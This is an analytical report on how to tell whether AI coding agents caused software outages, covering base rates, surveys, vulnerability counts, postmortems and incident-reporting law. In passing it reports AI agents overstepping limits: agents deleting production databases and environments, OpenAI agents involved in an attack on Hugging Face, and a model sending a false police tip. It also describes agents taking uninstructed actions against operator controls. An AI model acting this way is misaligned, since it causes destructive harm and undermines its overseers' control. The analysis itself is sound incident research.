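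Neither question rules out other causes. The parcel company's database had no check to stop anyone from deleting a table that a scheduled program needed. Such a check would have prevented the outage. The outage also would not have happened if the agent had reached the correct conclusion, and it could have looked at a full year of records instead of 30 days.

### A graded scale of findings

The evidence is often incomplete, so a yes-or-no answer about whether AI caused a failure usually overstates what investigators know. Sidhu and colleagues describe an existing classification of AI incidents that marks each label as "known" or "potential". The scale below makes finer distinctions and applies them to cases from 2025 and 2026.

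| Finding | Evidence required | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AI shown to be a cause | Reliable records identify the harmful change and AI's part in it, and strong evidence shows that the failure would not have happened otherwise | OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face |
| AI probably a cause | Records or credible reports identify the change and AI's part, but what would have happened otherwise is a matter of judgement | Kiro's deletion at AWS |
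| AI involved, effect unclear | Records show that AI took part, but not whether the failure would have happened anyway | SaaStr's lost database |
| AI probably not a cause | Well-supported evidence explains the important steps without AI | The router in Arkansas |
| AI's part cannot be determined | Investigators have looked for the necessary records, but these are missing or the organisation has not released them | Who or what wrote Microsoft's July fix |

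The top grade requires either records that the AI could not have altered or matching records from two organisations, as OpenAI and Hugging Face had. An agent's statement that it caused the failure is not enough. The grade "AI probably not a cause" also requires positive evidence. A commit without a trailer doesn't qualify, because AI wrote every commit in the mathematical proof project and most of them had no trailer.

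Investigators should specify which of AI's roles a finding covers. For example, AI probably did not cause Microsoft's outage by acting directly, but whether it wrote the fix cannot be determined. They should also specify whose evidence they used, since a company's own engineers may be able to answer questions that outsiders cannot.

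## Whether AI-assisted changes fail more often

A count of outages that involve AI means little without knowing how many changes involve it, so tracing one failure to AI doesn't show whether AI makes failures more common. When the Financial Times reported on Amazon's store outages, Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models, wrote that "big problems have indeed started to arrive", but those outages alone don't show whether AI-assisted changes fail more often.

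### The base-rate problem

Suppose a company makes 4,000 changes a month, 3,000 of them with AI, and 2 percent of changes fail whether or not AI helped. AI is then involved in 60 of the 80 failures, or 75 percent, only because it is involved in 75 percent of all changes.

Now suppose that 3 percent of the AI-assisted changes fail, and still 2 percent of the others.

| | Changes | Failures | Failures expected at 2% | Excess |
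|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted | 3,000 | 90 | 60 | 30 |
| Other | 1,000 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| All | 4,000 | 110 | 80 | 30 |

If r1 is the failure rate of AI-assisted changes and r0 the rate of other changes, then n AI-assisted changes produce n × r1 failures. At the other rate they would have produced n × r0. The difference, as a share of the failures among AI-assisted changes, is the excess fraction:

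(r1 − r0) / r1

In this example, the excess share of AI-involved failures is (3 − 2) / 3, or one third. AI is involved in about 82 percent of all failures (90 of 110), but only about 27 percent (30 of 110) are excess. A headline based on the 82 percent would be accurate but would make the problem look three times as large as it is.

An outsider could estimate the excess fraction without knowing either failure rate, using two ratios that companies rarely publish. Here, the ratio of AI-assisted to other failures is 4.5 (90 to 20), and the ratio of AI-assisted to other changes is 3. Dividing 4.5 by 3 gives r1 / r0 = 1.5, so the excess fraction is 1 − 1/1.5, which is again one third.

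### From a failure rate to the cause of one failure

The excess fraction equals the probability that AI caused a given failure only if there is no confounding, meaning that AI-assisted and other changes are otherwise equally likely to fail, and if AI never prevents a failure. Both assumptions are doubtful, so we can't conclude that each of the 90 failures has a one in three chance of having been caused by AI.

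AI-assisted changes differ from other changes in the kind of work involved and in who does it, which can bias comparisons of failure rates. *AI Code in the Wild* (2025), which examined 1,000 leading GitHub projects, found AI-written code concentrated in tests, documentation and other routine work, while people still wrote most of the core logic and security-critical settings. This would make AI look safer than it is. But *On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source projects, found a bias in the other direction, since 67.5 percent of the contributions people made with AI came from contributors who did not own the code and presumably knew it less well.

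The mix of contributors can also create a difference that has little to do with AI. In the repositories of 224 organisations, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that people reviewed AI-assisted changes less often, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the changes by contributor.

But some differences between the two groups may be effects of AI rather than confounders. If AI leads engineers to make larger changes, or reviewers to read less closely, the resulting failures are part of AI's effect. A comparison that adjusts for change size and review quality would wrongly exclude that part.

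AI probably also prevents some failures, for example by handling an empty list when an engineer would have forgotten to. In the worked example, 60 of the 3,000 AI-assisted changes would have failed if engineers had made them by hand. If AI prevented 20 of those failures, only 40 of the 90 actual failures would have happened anyway, and AI caused the other 50, or 56 percent. Without confounding, the excess fraction is therefore a minimum for the probability that AI caused a failure. With confounding, it may be too high or too low.

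### Rate and volume

AI can also increase the number of failures by increasing the number of changes, even if no change becomes riskier. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer had told staff in June 2025 to double their output with AI. By April 2026, the average active developer was submitting 2.09 times as many pull requests (proposed changes that colleagues can review before accepting) as in early 2025.

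A team that makes 1,000 changes a month at a failure rate of 2 percent has 20 failures. If it makes 2,090 changes at the same rate, it has about 42. The excess fraction is zero, but customers see about twice as many failures. A careful engineer making the same changes would have had as many failures, so by that comparison AI caused none of the additional 22. But if the comparison is with what the team would have done without AI, then AI caused the failures that came from changes nobody would otherwise have made.

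AI may not have caused all of the growth in pull requests. The main estimate by He and colleagues, which compares developers with coworkers in the same month, is that AI raised each developer's output by a factor of 1.46. That increase would turn 20 failures into about 29. The company may find the extra failures acceptable because developers also submitted more new features, although the study could not measure the value of those features.

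Greater volume may eventually raise the failure rate too. The company's pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. The share with any human review fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share with a reviewer's comment fell from about 39 to 21 percent. Automated reviewers covered much of the difference. Overloaded reviewers may miss faults in handwritten code as well as AI-written code. Both failure rates would then rise, and comparing them would understate the harm.

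### Reverts, fixes and failed builds

The same study provides some of the best evidence on code quality within a company. It covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026, and compares each developer's work before and after they began using AI. The company supplied the data but took no part in the analysis. The share of pull requests that the company accepted fell from 91 to 85 percent, and the share that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, declined slightly. He and colleagues interpret these results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

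However, a count of reverts includes harmless changes that developers undid, for example because a feature was no longer wanted. It also misses outages that engineers end by restarting a server or changing a setting, as they often do. It would have missed the deletions at PocketOS and DataTalks.Club, because those came from commands that an agent ran. And because He and colleagues counted reverts without matching them to the changes they undid, their data can't show whether developers undid AI-assisted changes more often than others.

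Bug fixes are harder to interpret. The study estimates that, at the level of AI use in April 2026, developers submitted 2.6 times as many fixes as before, compared with 1.8 times as many pull requests overall. Either AI introduced more bugs or developers had more time to fix old ones. Developers were more likely to submit a fix in the week after an AI-assisted change, but they were also more likely, by a similar margin, to submit a new feature. This suggests that the extra fixes came from developers doing more work overall rather than from faults in the AI-assisted changes.

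Data from CircleCI, which runs automated builds and tests, covers many more companies but an earlier stage of the work. According to Thoughtworks, a report based on 28 million runs found that only 70.8 percent of runs on teams' main code succeeded, a five-year low. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem*, in CircleCI's newsletter Confident Commit (2026), reports that success rates had recovered by August 2026. A failed build means a check caught a problem, often before customers could notice it, so more failed builds need not mean more outages. The recovery suggests that teams or their tools adapted, and that results from 2025 may already be out of date.

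Averages can also hide large differences between companies. DX's *State of AI Impact in Engineering Q2 Report* found that many organisations' change failure rates now swing by as much as three percentage points around an industry benchmark of 4 percent. DX, which sells software for measuring engineering work, concludes that AI amplified these swings but did not create them. If one company's rate rose from 4 to 7 percent while another's fell from 4 to 1, the average would not change.

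### What the DORA survey found

The *DORA 2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development Report* (DeBellis, Storer and colleagues, 2025) draws on a survey of nearly 5,000 technology professionals by Google's DORA research programme. According to TechTarget, higher AI use was associated with greater instability, a measure that combines how often changes fail with how much rework they need. This association was stronger than the one between AI use and the amount of software delivered. Google sells AI coding tools, which makes an unfavourable finding somewhat more credible.

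The survey can't supply values for r1 and r0. DORA's lead, Nathan Harvey, told TechTarget that it measured effects in standard deviations and that the numbers are relative. The survey also relates people's AI use to the results they report, and doesn't compare individual changes. A team under pressure to release quickly might both use more AI and test less carefully.

According to the blog post *The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game* (7ynk3r, 2026), the model in a later DORA report on AI's financial returns assumes or predicts that the share of changes that fail rises from 5 to 6 percent after a company adopts AI. If AI caused the whole rise, it would account for about one failure in six. The post also cites a 242 percent rise in incidents per pull request and a rise of nearly 60 percent in monthly incidents. Both could be true of the same teams only if they were making less than half as many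 pull requests as before, so the two figures probably come from different data.

### Why four in five managers report an AI incident

Several companies that sell tools for checking software have surveyed managers and engineers about whether AI-written code has caused them trouble. Stokel-Walker's *AI code causes real world production outages* (2026) is based on the most recent survey. The research firm Coleman Parkes conducted it for the debugging company Undo, according to InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026). New Relic's survey, described in Express Computer's *New Relic report reveals AI-generated code grades higher in review*, produced a similar result, as did Checksum (2026) and Qodo's *89% of Enterprise Engineering Teams Have Experienced an AI-Generated Code Incident*.

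| Survey | Company's business | Respondents | Reported an AI-linked incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undo | Debugging | 300 senior engineering leaders | 81% in six months |
| New Relic | Monitoring | 200 technology managers | 82% in six months |
| Checksum | Testing | 105 engineering leaders | 61% in 90 days |
| Qodo | Code review | 500 engineers and leaders | 89% |

Percentages this high would be likely even if AI added no risk. In New Relic's survey, 67 percent of respondents said AI wrote or substantially reworked between 51 and 75 percent of their organisation's code each week. Suppose AI helps with 60 percent of a company's changes and these fail as often as the rest. If the company has two failures in six months, the chance that at least one involves AI is 84 percent (1 − 0.4²). With five failures, it is 99 percent.

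Managers may also believe that AI caused an incident without anyone having traced the cause. Stokel-Walker's opening summary describes outages "as a result of AI code", but Undo's finding was about incidents "linked to" the use of AI coding tools. A manager could truthfully report such a link because the team was using AI that month. In the same survey, 93 percent said an AI hallucination had led to a wrong diagnosis of an issue's root cause, which is a reason to be cautious about their other diagnoses.

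Qodo's survey contains a stronger claim that one in four organisations, or about 125 respondents, had suffered a complete outage directly caused by AI-written code. If even a tenth of them were right, there would be about a dozen such outages, far more than are on public record. But nobody has published the evidence behind these answers, and a complete outage at a company may not be a major incident for anyone outside it.

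In its study, New Relic also claims that AI-written code introduces close to twice as many critical problems in live use as peer-reviewed human code, according to Help Net Security's *Senior engineers are spending their week cleaning up AI-generated code* (2026). If that were a measured ratio, the excess fraction would be nearly half. But 62 percent of the managers said their teams often trusted AI's code enough to release it without checking every line, so the comparison is partly between unreviewed and reviewed code.

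Harness (2026), which sells software for testing and releasing code, surveyed 700 engineers and managers. Of those who used AI coding tools several times a day, 69 percent reported frequent problems when releasing AI-written code. But 45 percent of this group released code at least daily, compared with 15 percent of those who used the tools weekly, so they would have had more problems even at the same failure rate. Their teams also took longer to recover from incidents, 7.6 hours on average compared with 6.3. More frequent releases explain the slower recovery less easily, but the heaviest users may also run more complicated systems.

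### Counting published vulnerabilities

Security flaws are better documented publicly than outages because researchers and companies publish many of them in a shared catalogue under CVE numbers. Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* looks for flaws that AI-written code introduced. By 24 March 2026, it had scanned 46,831 security advisories dating from May 2025 onward and found 78 AI-linked CVEs, 43 of them critical or high-severity.

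That is about 0.2 percent of the advisories, but AI may also have written some of the other flaws. Only 24 percent of the advisories came with a fix, and it is hard to trace a flaw to its origin without one. In The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*, Hanqing Zhao, one of the researchers, called an earlier total of 74 a lower bound and not a ratio, and estimated that the true number was 5 to 10 times higher. He based this on projects such as OpenClaw, which appears to be largely AI-written. OpenClaw has more than 300 advisories, but the team could confirm only about 20 cases because most traces of AI were gone. Other projects may have lost fewer traces, so his estimate could be too high.

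The monthly count of vulnerabilities linked to AI-generated code rose from 6 in January to 15 in February and at least 35 in March, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*. We can't tell whether this code became less safe or just more common without knowing how much of it was in use. Better labeling of AI-written commits could also raise the count.

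Scans of AI-written code alone can't show whether it has more weaknesses than code people write. Researchers would have to run the same scan on comparable human-written code. *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* (Schreiber and Tippe, 2025) examined 7,703 public files credited to AI tools and found no recognisable weakness in 87.9 percent of them. IT Brew reports that the security company Veracode found vulnerabilities in 45 percent of AI-generated code. The large difference suggests that the result depends heavily on which code and which weaknesses a study covers.

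Many vulnerabilities also never lead to incidents, because nobody exploits them. Most of this evidence comes from public code, so it doesn't measure failures in companies' internal systems. *AI Code in the Wild* found nearly identical insecure passages in unrelated projects, apparently because developers had used the same models. A flaw shared by many companies could do more damage than a different flaw in each, and failure rates don't measure that risk.

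### Amazon's claim to have seen no evidence

Amazon's statement about mistakes with AI tools is weak evidence because the company hasn't said how thoroughly it has looked. Its lack of "compelling evidence" would strongly suggest that AI-assisted changes don't fail more often if it had labelled millions of changes as AI-assisted or not and found equal failure rates, but it could truthfully say the same thing if it had never made the comparison.

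The "trend of incidents" in the draft note to Amazon's retail staff could also arise if AI-assisted changes fail as often as other changes but AI tools let engineers make many more changes.

Amazon's statement that only one of its recent outages was related to AI doesn't show whether AI-assisted changes fail more often either. Suppose the review covered four incidents and AI had helped with half of the store's changes. If AI made no difference to the failure rate, an average of two of the four incidents would involve it, but there would be a 31 percent chance that one or none did. Even if AI-assisted changes failed one and a half times as often as others, that chance would be about 18 percent.

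### Data that would settle the matter

A company would need to record how AI contributed to each change, who reviewed it and which system it affected. It would also need to trace each incident to a change and rate its severity, preferably using investigators who don't know whether AI was involved. The records should include both code changes and commands that agents run on live systems. The company should track each change for at least six months to catch latent defects like those at Microsoft and CrowdStrike.

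The most convincing test would be to give AI tools to randomly chosen teams and count serious incidents per change and per month. Assigning whole teams would capture the effects of overloaded reviewers, at least if teams review their own work. But few companies would now take AI away from half their teams, and changes made without AI are becoming too rare to serve as a natural comparison group. By the end of He and colleagues' study, about 90 percent of pull requests at the company carried an AI label. Companies could still randomly vary what agents are allowed to do, such as whether they can change live systems without approval.

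Ordinary failures are common enough to study this way. A company needs about 3,800 changes in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between failure rates of 2 and 3 percent at the usual standard of statistical significance. Major outages are much rarer. If they followed 2 in 100,000 ordinary changes and 3 in 100,000 AI-assisted ones, a company would need about 3.9 million changes in each group for the same test. The total would be roughly 40 times the number of changes that He and colleagues studied. Only the largest technology companies, or several companies that pooled their records, could make that comparison.

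## What companies disclose and what the law makes them report

Outsiders who want to trace an outage or compare failure rates depend on what companies reveal. Some companies publish a technical report, some write a private one that reaches the press, and others give the public a sentence or two. Several laws require companies to report serious failures, but most of these reports stay confidential.

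### What a postmortem contains

A public postmortem usually covers when the failure began and ended, whom it affected, how engineers responded, what caused it and what the company will change. Microsoft's final report on its November outage includes a detailed timeline of how engineers found and fixed the fault, according to Windows Central. ITPro reported that Microsoft posted the full account on an administration site for customers and a shorter one on X.

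Google's postmortem template, in its 2016 book *Site Reliability Engineering*, has fields for the impact, root causes, trigger, detection and resolution, among others, but none for who or what wrote the faulty change. Google published it years before companies gave coding agents access to their systems, but the omission also fits the tradition of "blameless" postmortems. John Allspaw, then at Etsy, argued in *Blameless PostMortems and a Just Culture* (2012) that engineers who fear punishment will withhold details that investigators need. Investigators should therefore ask why an action seemed reasonable at the time and why the system let it do so much damage.

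Postmortems that avoid blaming engineers could still say that a model wrote a change, without naming the engineer who used it. Investigators might see no reason to mention the model, but the argument for protecting engineers, who could lose their jobs, doesn't apply to it. A model is more like the other tools in a system. Postmortems often name the database or network equipment that failed so that other users can check their own, and they could name an AI tool for the same reason.

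### Published, leaked and missing accounts

A published technical report gives outsiders the most detail, but the company decides which questions to answer. Microsoft, for example, did not say in its report who or what wrote the July fix. OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face attack was more useful for judging AI's role, partly because outside researchers could check it against the agents' transcripts.

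Leaked documents can reveal what a company would rather not disclose. Amazon's internal note about generative AI and Meta's data exposure both became public this way. However, readers often see only a few quoted phrases, chosen by someone who may have a grievance, and the company can dispute them without releasing the rest of the document.

Some organisations give too little detail to show whether AI was involved. JPMorgan blamed a "software bug". Apple said an internal update, not a cyberattack, caused its November outage, according to Khaleej Times' *Tech outage wave reaches US government; Trump says all is 'fine'* (2026).

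People can then give speculation more weight than it deserves. Freedom Bunker's *AI Is Outrunning America's Cyber Defenses* (2026) recounts that Markwayne Mullin, the homeland security secretary, told Fox News that AI running on outdated systems might be causing the outages. He was repeating a theory from someone in the tech industry whom he would not name.

### Reasons to disclose or withhold

When Amazon or Microsoft investigates one of its own failures, admitting that AI contributed could reduce sales of its coding tools. A business that only buys such a tool has an incentive to blame the supplier, even for the effects of its own weak backups. A company's account is therefore stronger evidence when it goes against the company's interest, as when a seller admits that AI contributed or a buyer accepts blame.

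Legal risk affects both voluntary disclosures and legally required reports. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, points out that a candid report may reveal what engineers knew and when, which helps plaintiffs and prosecutors as well as people trying to prevent the next incident. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI, alleging that it had knowingly developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026). OpenAI had published its account of the Hugging Face attack three months earlier. The lawsuit gives other companies' lawyers a reason to recommend shorter reports, even if the state's case doesn't rely on that account.

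Customers and insurers could also use an admission against the company. A customer might demand compensation after learning that an agent had changed a live system without review. An insurer might raise its premium or contest a claim, depending on the policy.

Companies also have reasons to publish. A clear explanation can reassure customers who are thinking of leaving, and a company is usually better off revealing an embarrassing fact itself than having a newspaper reveal it. Anthropic searched its own records and published what it found a few days after OpenAI's announcement.

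Companies also have a reasonable argument for leaving AI out of a postmortem, which is that naming a tool can distract readers from the missing safeguard that let one mistake do so much harm. Much of the coverage of Kiro was about a rogue AI, and little of it was about permissions. But a postmortem can name both the tool and the safeguard, and the safeguard a company needs may depend on the tool. For example, a limit on how many changes one account can make in an hour matters more for an agent than for a person.

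Another argument against disclosure is that internal details help attackers, which is true of a list of which accounts can delete a database. A company could give such sensitive details to a regulator in confidence and still publish that a model wrote the faulty change and one engineer reviewed it, which would tell attackers very little.

### What the law requires

Some of the main reporting rules apply to AI developers and concern severe harm, while the rest apply to organisations whose systems fail, whatever the cause.

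| Rule | Who reports | Threshold | Deadline | Public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incident | Without undue delay | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Serious incident probably linked to the system | 15 days, or 2 for critical infrastructure | No |
| EU Digital Operational Resilience Act | Banks, insurers and other financial firms | Major computer incident, judged by clients affected, length, cost and similar measures | 4 hours after classifying it as major and within 24 of noticing it; full reports later | No |
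| EU NIS2 Directive | Operators in important sectors, including cloud providers | Severe disruption or financial loss, or considerable damage to others | 24 hours for a warning, 72 for a notification, then a month for a final report | Only if authorities choose |
| SEC Form 8-K, Item 1.05 | Companies listed in the US | Material cybersecurity incident | 4 business days after judging it material | Yes |
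| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Certain deaths or injuries, catastrophic harm, or dangerous deception by a model | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Anonymised annual summary |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large developers of frontier models | Similar to California's | 72 hours | Annual report by the state |

Suppose that a released model had written the faulty fix behind Microsoft's outage. The rules for AI developers would probably not reveal it.

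The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment (DLA Piper, 2025). Exchange Online recovered within a day, so the disruption was not irreversible. The outage might have qualified if it had delayed treatment and seriously harmed a patient, because the definition includes indirect harm.

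Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or to keep critical infrastructure safe, and these do not include ordinary coding assistants. Providers must report an incident within 15 days of learning of it, or sooner if they find that their system was a likely cause, according to RGPD's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents*. The provider therefore makes the first judgement about causation. The rules for high-risk systems now take effect on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and on 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Article 73 will probably have little practical effect before then.

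Article 55 fits the example better because it covers the most capable general-purpose models and has applied since August 2025. Developers send the reports it requires to the European Commission's AI Office. But a developer would first have to learn what its customer had used the model for, and the customer has no general duty to disclose this. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the AI Office will now also supervise AI systems whose provider developed the underlying model. This puts more systems under one regulator but doesn't lower the threshold for a report.

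SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The Microsoft outage may have cost several times that amount, but the harm must also come from certain conduct, such as helping to make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or escaping the developer's control. Writing a defective fix is not conduct of this kind. Governor Gavin Newsom's plan of November 2026 would extend California's disclosure rules to loss-of-control incidents like the Hugging Face attack, but not to ordinary software defects.

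The rules for operators cover accidental outages as well as attacks. Under NIS2, Microsoft would have to tell European authorities the likely root cause of an outage or attack, and the Digital Operational Resilience Act requires the same of a bank. The standard form for financial firms sorts root causes into malicious actions, process failures, system failures, human error and external events. A firm can mention AI in its written explanation but can complete the form accurately without doing so. If it does mention AI, the supervisor will know, but the public usually won't.

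Item 1.05 is the only rule in the table that automatically makes every report public. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted it in 2023 for "unauthorized" occurrences that threaten a company's systems or data. The SEC explained that these can include accidents, such as a mistake that exposes customer data. Meta's exposure could therefore fall within the definition, though it was almost certainly too small to matter to investors. An outage caused by a defect in an approved update seems to fall outside it. A company that must report has to describe the incident's nature, scope, timing and impact, but not who or what wrote the faulty code.

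Federal agencies moved closer to AI-specific reporting in October 2026 with voluntary guidance, described by Hoefer, on what the government calls a "super intelligence control incident". In such an incident, an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls. An incident can count even if it affects nobody outside the developer. The guidance also covers near misses and recommends tamper-resistant logs and root-cause analysis. But it concerns the training and evaluation of advanced agents, so it wouldn't cover an engineer using Kiro to repair a live service.

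Developers also exchange some information privately. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, have agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). The agreement covers only national security and public safety risks, so few ordinary outages would fall under it.

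### Proposals after the November outages

The November outages led to hearings, demands for investigation and several bills, but Congress had not passed a new reporting law by early December. The House Homeland Security Committee questioned Mullin, Clayton and a senior FBI official on 18 November, according to Sözcü's *Dev kriz çözülemiyor*. Representative Delia Ramirez called for investigations into the outages, according to Common Dreams' *'We Demand Transparency and Investigations,' Says Ramirez* (2026).

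The most relevant bill is the ROOT CAUSE Act, which two House members, one from each party, introduced on the day of the hearing. It would create a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board within the cybersecurity agency CISA. The board would identify the root causes of significant cyber incidents but could not enforce rules or assign liability, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents*. A majority of its members would have to vote for each investigation.

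Such a board could ask who wrote Microsoft's July fix if "cyber incidents" include accidental outages. ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* leaves this unclear, since the examples it gives are attacks linked to AI or cyber terrorism. Companies might also remain cautious if plaintiffs could use the board's findings. US law keeps the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports out of damages suits, and a similar rule might make companies more candid.

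Another of the bills, the AI INSIGHT Act, would require federal civilian agencies to identify the agents on their networks, limit their access and monitor what they do. This would create some of the provenance records that investigators now lack. The bill would not apply to private companies or, presumably, to the NSA's classified network.

Senator Warner wants companies to disclose AI-related risks. In WVTF's *Sen. Mark Warner doesn't believe rogue AI or a foreign actors are* (2026), he says that with rules in place, "we would have warned people" that patching might cause outages. WVTF describes the legislation as a proposal, but WTVR's *Warner on recent tech outages* reports that he introduced a bill last summer. Requiring companies to disclose risks could produce useful warnings, but it might not reveal whether AI contributed to a particular failure.

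Two bills that predate the outages would require AI developers to file reports. The AI Incident Reporting Act would give developers seven days to tell the Commerce Department about dangers such as models resisting shutdown or stolen model weights, according to Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*. The AI Kill Switch Act would require reports to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. The bill covers systems offered to third parties and excludes incidents in structured tests, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). It therefore seems aimed at released models in real use, but it applies to the companies that offer them, not to a bank whose engineers use one.

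### What the incident databases contain

Two public databases collect reports of AI incidents from many countries. Users submit reports, usually news articles, to the AI Incident Database, and editors group those about the same event. The OECD's monitor gathers news articles automatically and uses AI to summarise and label them. Both are convenient for finding cases, but neither has access to companies' internal records.

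Incident reports can depend heavily on secondary accounts. For example, the AI Incident Database's *How an AI Bot Named Kiro Took Down AWS Cost Explorer* (2026) reproduces a personal blog post. The post states as fact that AWS engineers discovered Kiro had deleted the environment, but Amazon has not confirmed this. The database's own heading is more careful and describes Kiro as "reportedly implicated".

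The OECD monitor's entry on Meta has a reasonable AI-generated summary, but the explanation of the entry's label is less reliable. It partly justifies the label by citing agents that attacked company systems and stole data, apparently because the source article discussed several incidents. It also treats all the harms as having occurred, although Meta reported no misuse of the data. Researchers who count the monitor's labels without reading the articles could therefore misjudge what happened.

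Both databases also miss incidents that nobody reports publicly. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, argues that the UK government should learn of new AI harms through established reporting processes rather than from the news.

### What few public cases can show

The small number of public cases is evidence of few incidents only to the extent that any others would have become public. For an AI-caused failure to be publicly known as one, someone must notice it and trace it to AI, and then the company must disclose AI's part or an insider must leak it.

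Suppose, with invented numbers, that each major incident caused by internal AI use has a 10 percent chance of being publicly identified as one. If ten had happened, there would be about a 35 percent chance that the public knew of none. With 28, that chance would fall to about 5 percent. If each incident instead had a 50 percent chance of being identified, the chance that all ten stayed hidden would be about 0.1 percent. These calculations treat the incidents as independent, but companies that share a habit of secrecy could hide many at once.

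Nobody knows the true probability, and it varies with the kind of incident. A large outage is impossible to hide, though AI's part in it may be easy to miss. A security failure can go unnoticed. According to Hoefer, an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026, and the company didn't detect this until late September. Khaleej Times reports that the insurance broker Marsh told reporters its clients had 105 cyber incidents in the last two weeks of October, up from 48 in the last two weeks of May. These counts don't show what caused the incidents.

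There is good reason to think major cases would become public. The Kiro story reached the press about two months after the incident, even though it affected only one service in one region, and the Meta story took about a week. A much larger failure would have more witnesses and attract more reporters. But both stories involved an agent doing something conspicuous. If a model wrote one faulty line in an ordinary update, perhaps only a few engineers would know, and they might not consider it important.

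The lack of public cases would be much stronger evidence if companies had to report, after every major outage, whether AI made, wrote or advised on the change that caused the outage, or found the flaw that change was meant to repair. Regulators could add this question to existing forms. It would need separate answers for "no" and "unknown", since a company without records can't honestly rule AI out. Independent investigators could then check a random sample of the answers against commit histories and agent logs.

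Regulators could publish the totals without naming companies. If 200 major outages produced 190 verified answers of "no", that would be good evidence that AI rarely contributed. If 150 of the answers were "unknown", a small number of confirmed cases would be only weak evidence of that. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) proposes a system that combines mandatory reports, voluntary reports and reports from the public. Reports from employees and customers could help reveal incidents that a company had missed or reported incorrectly.
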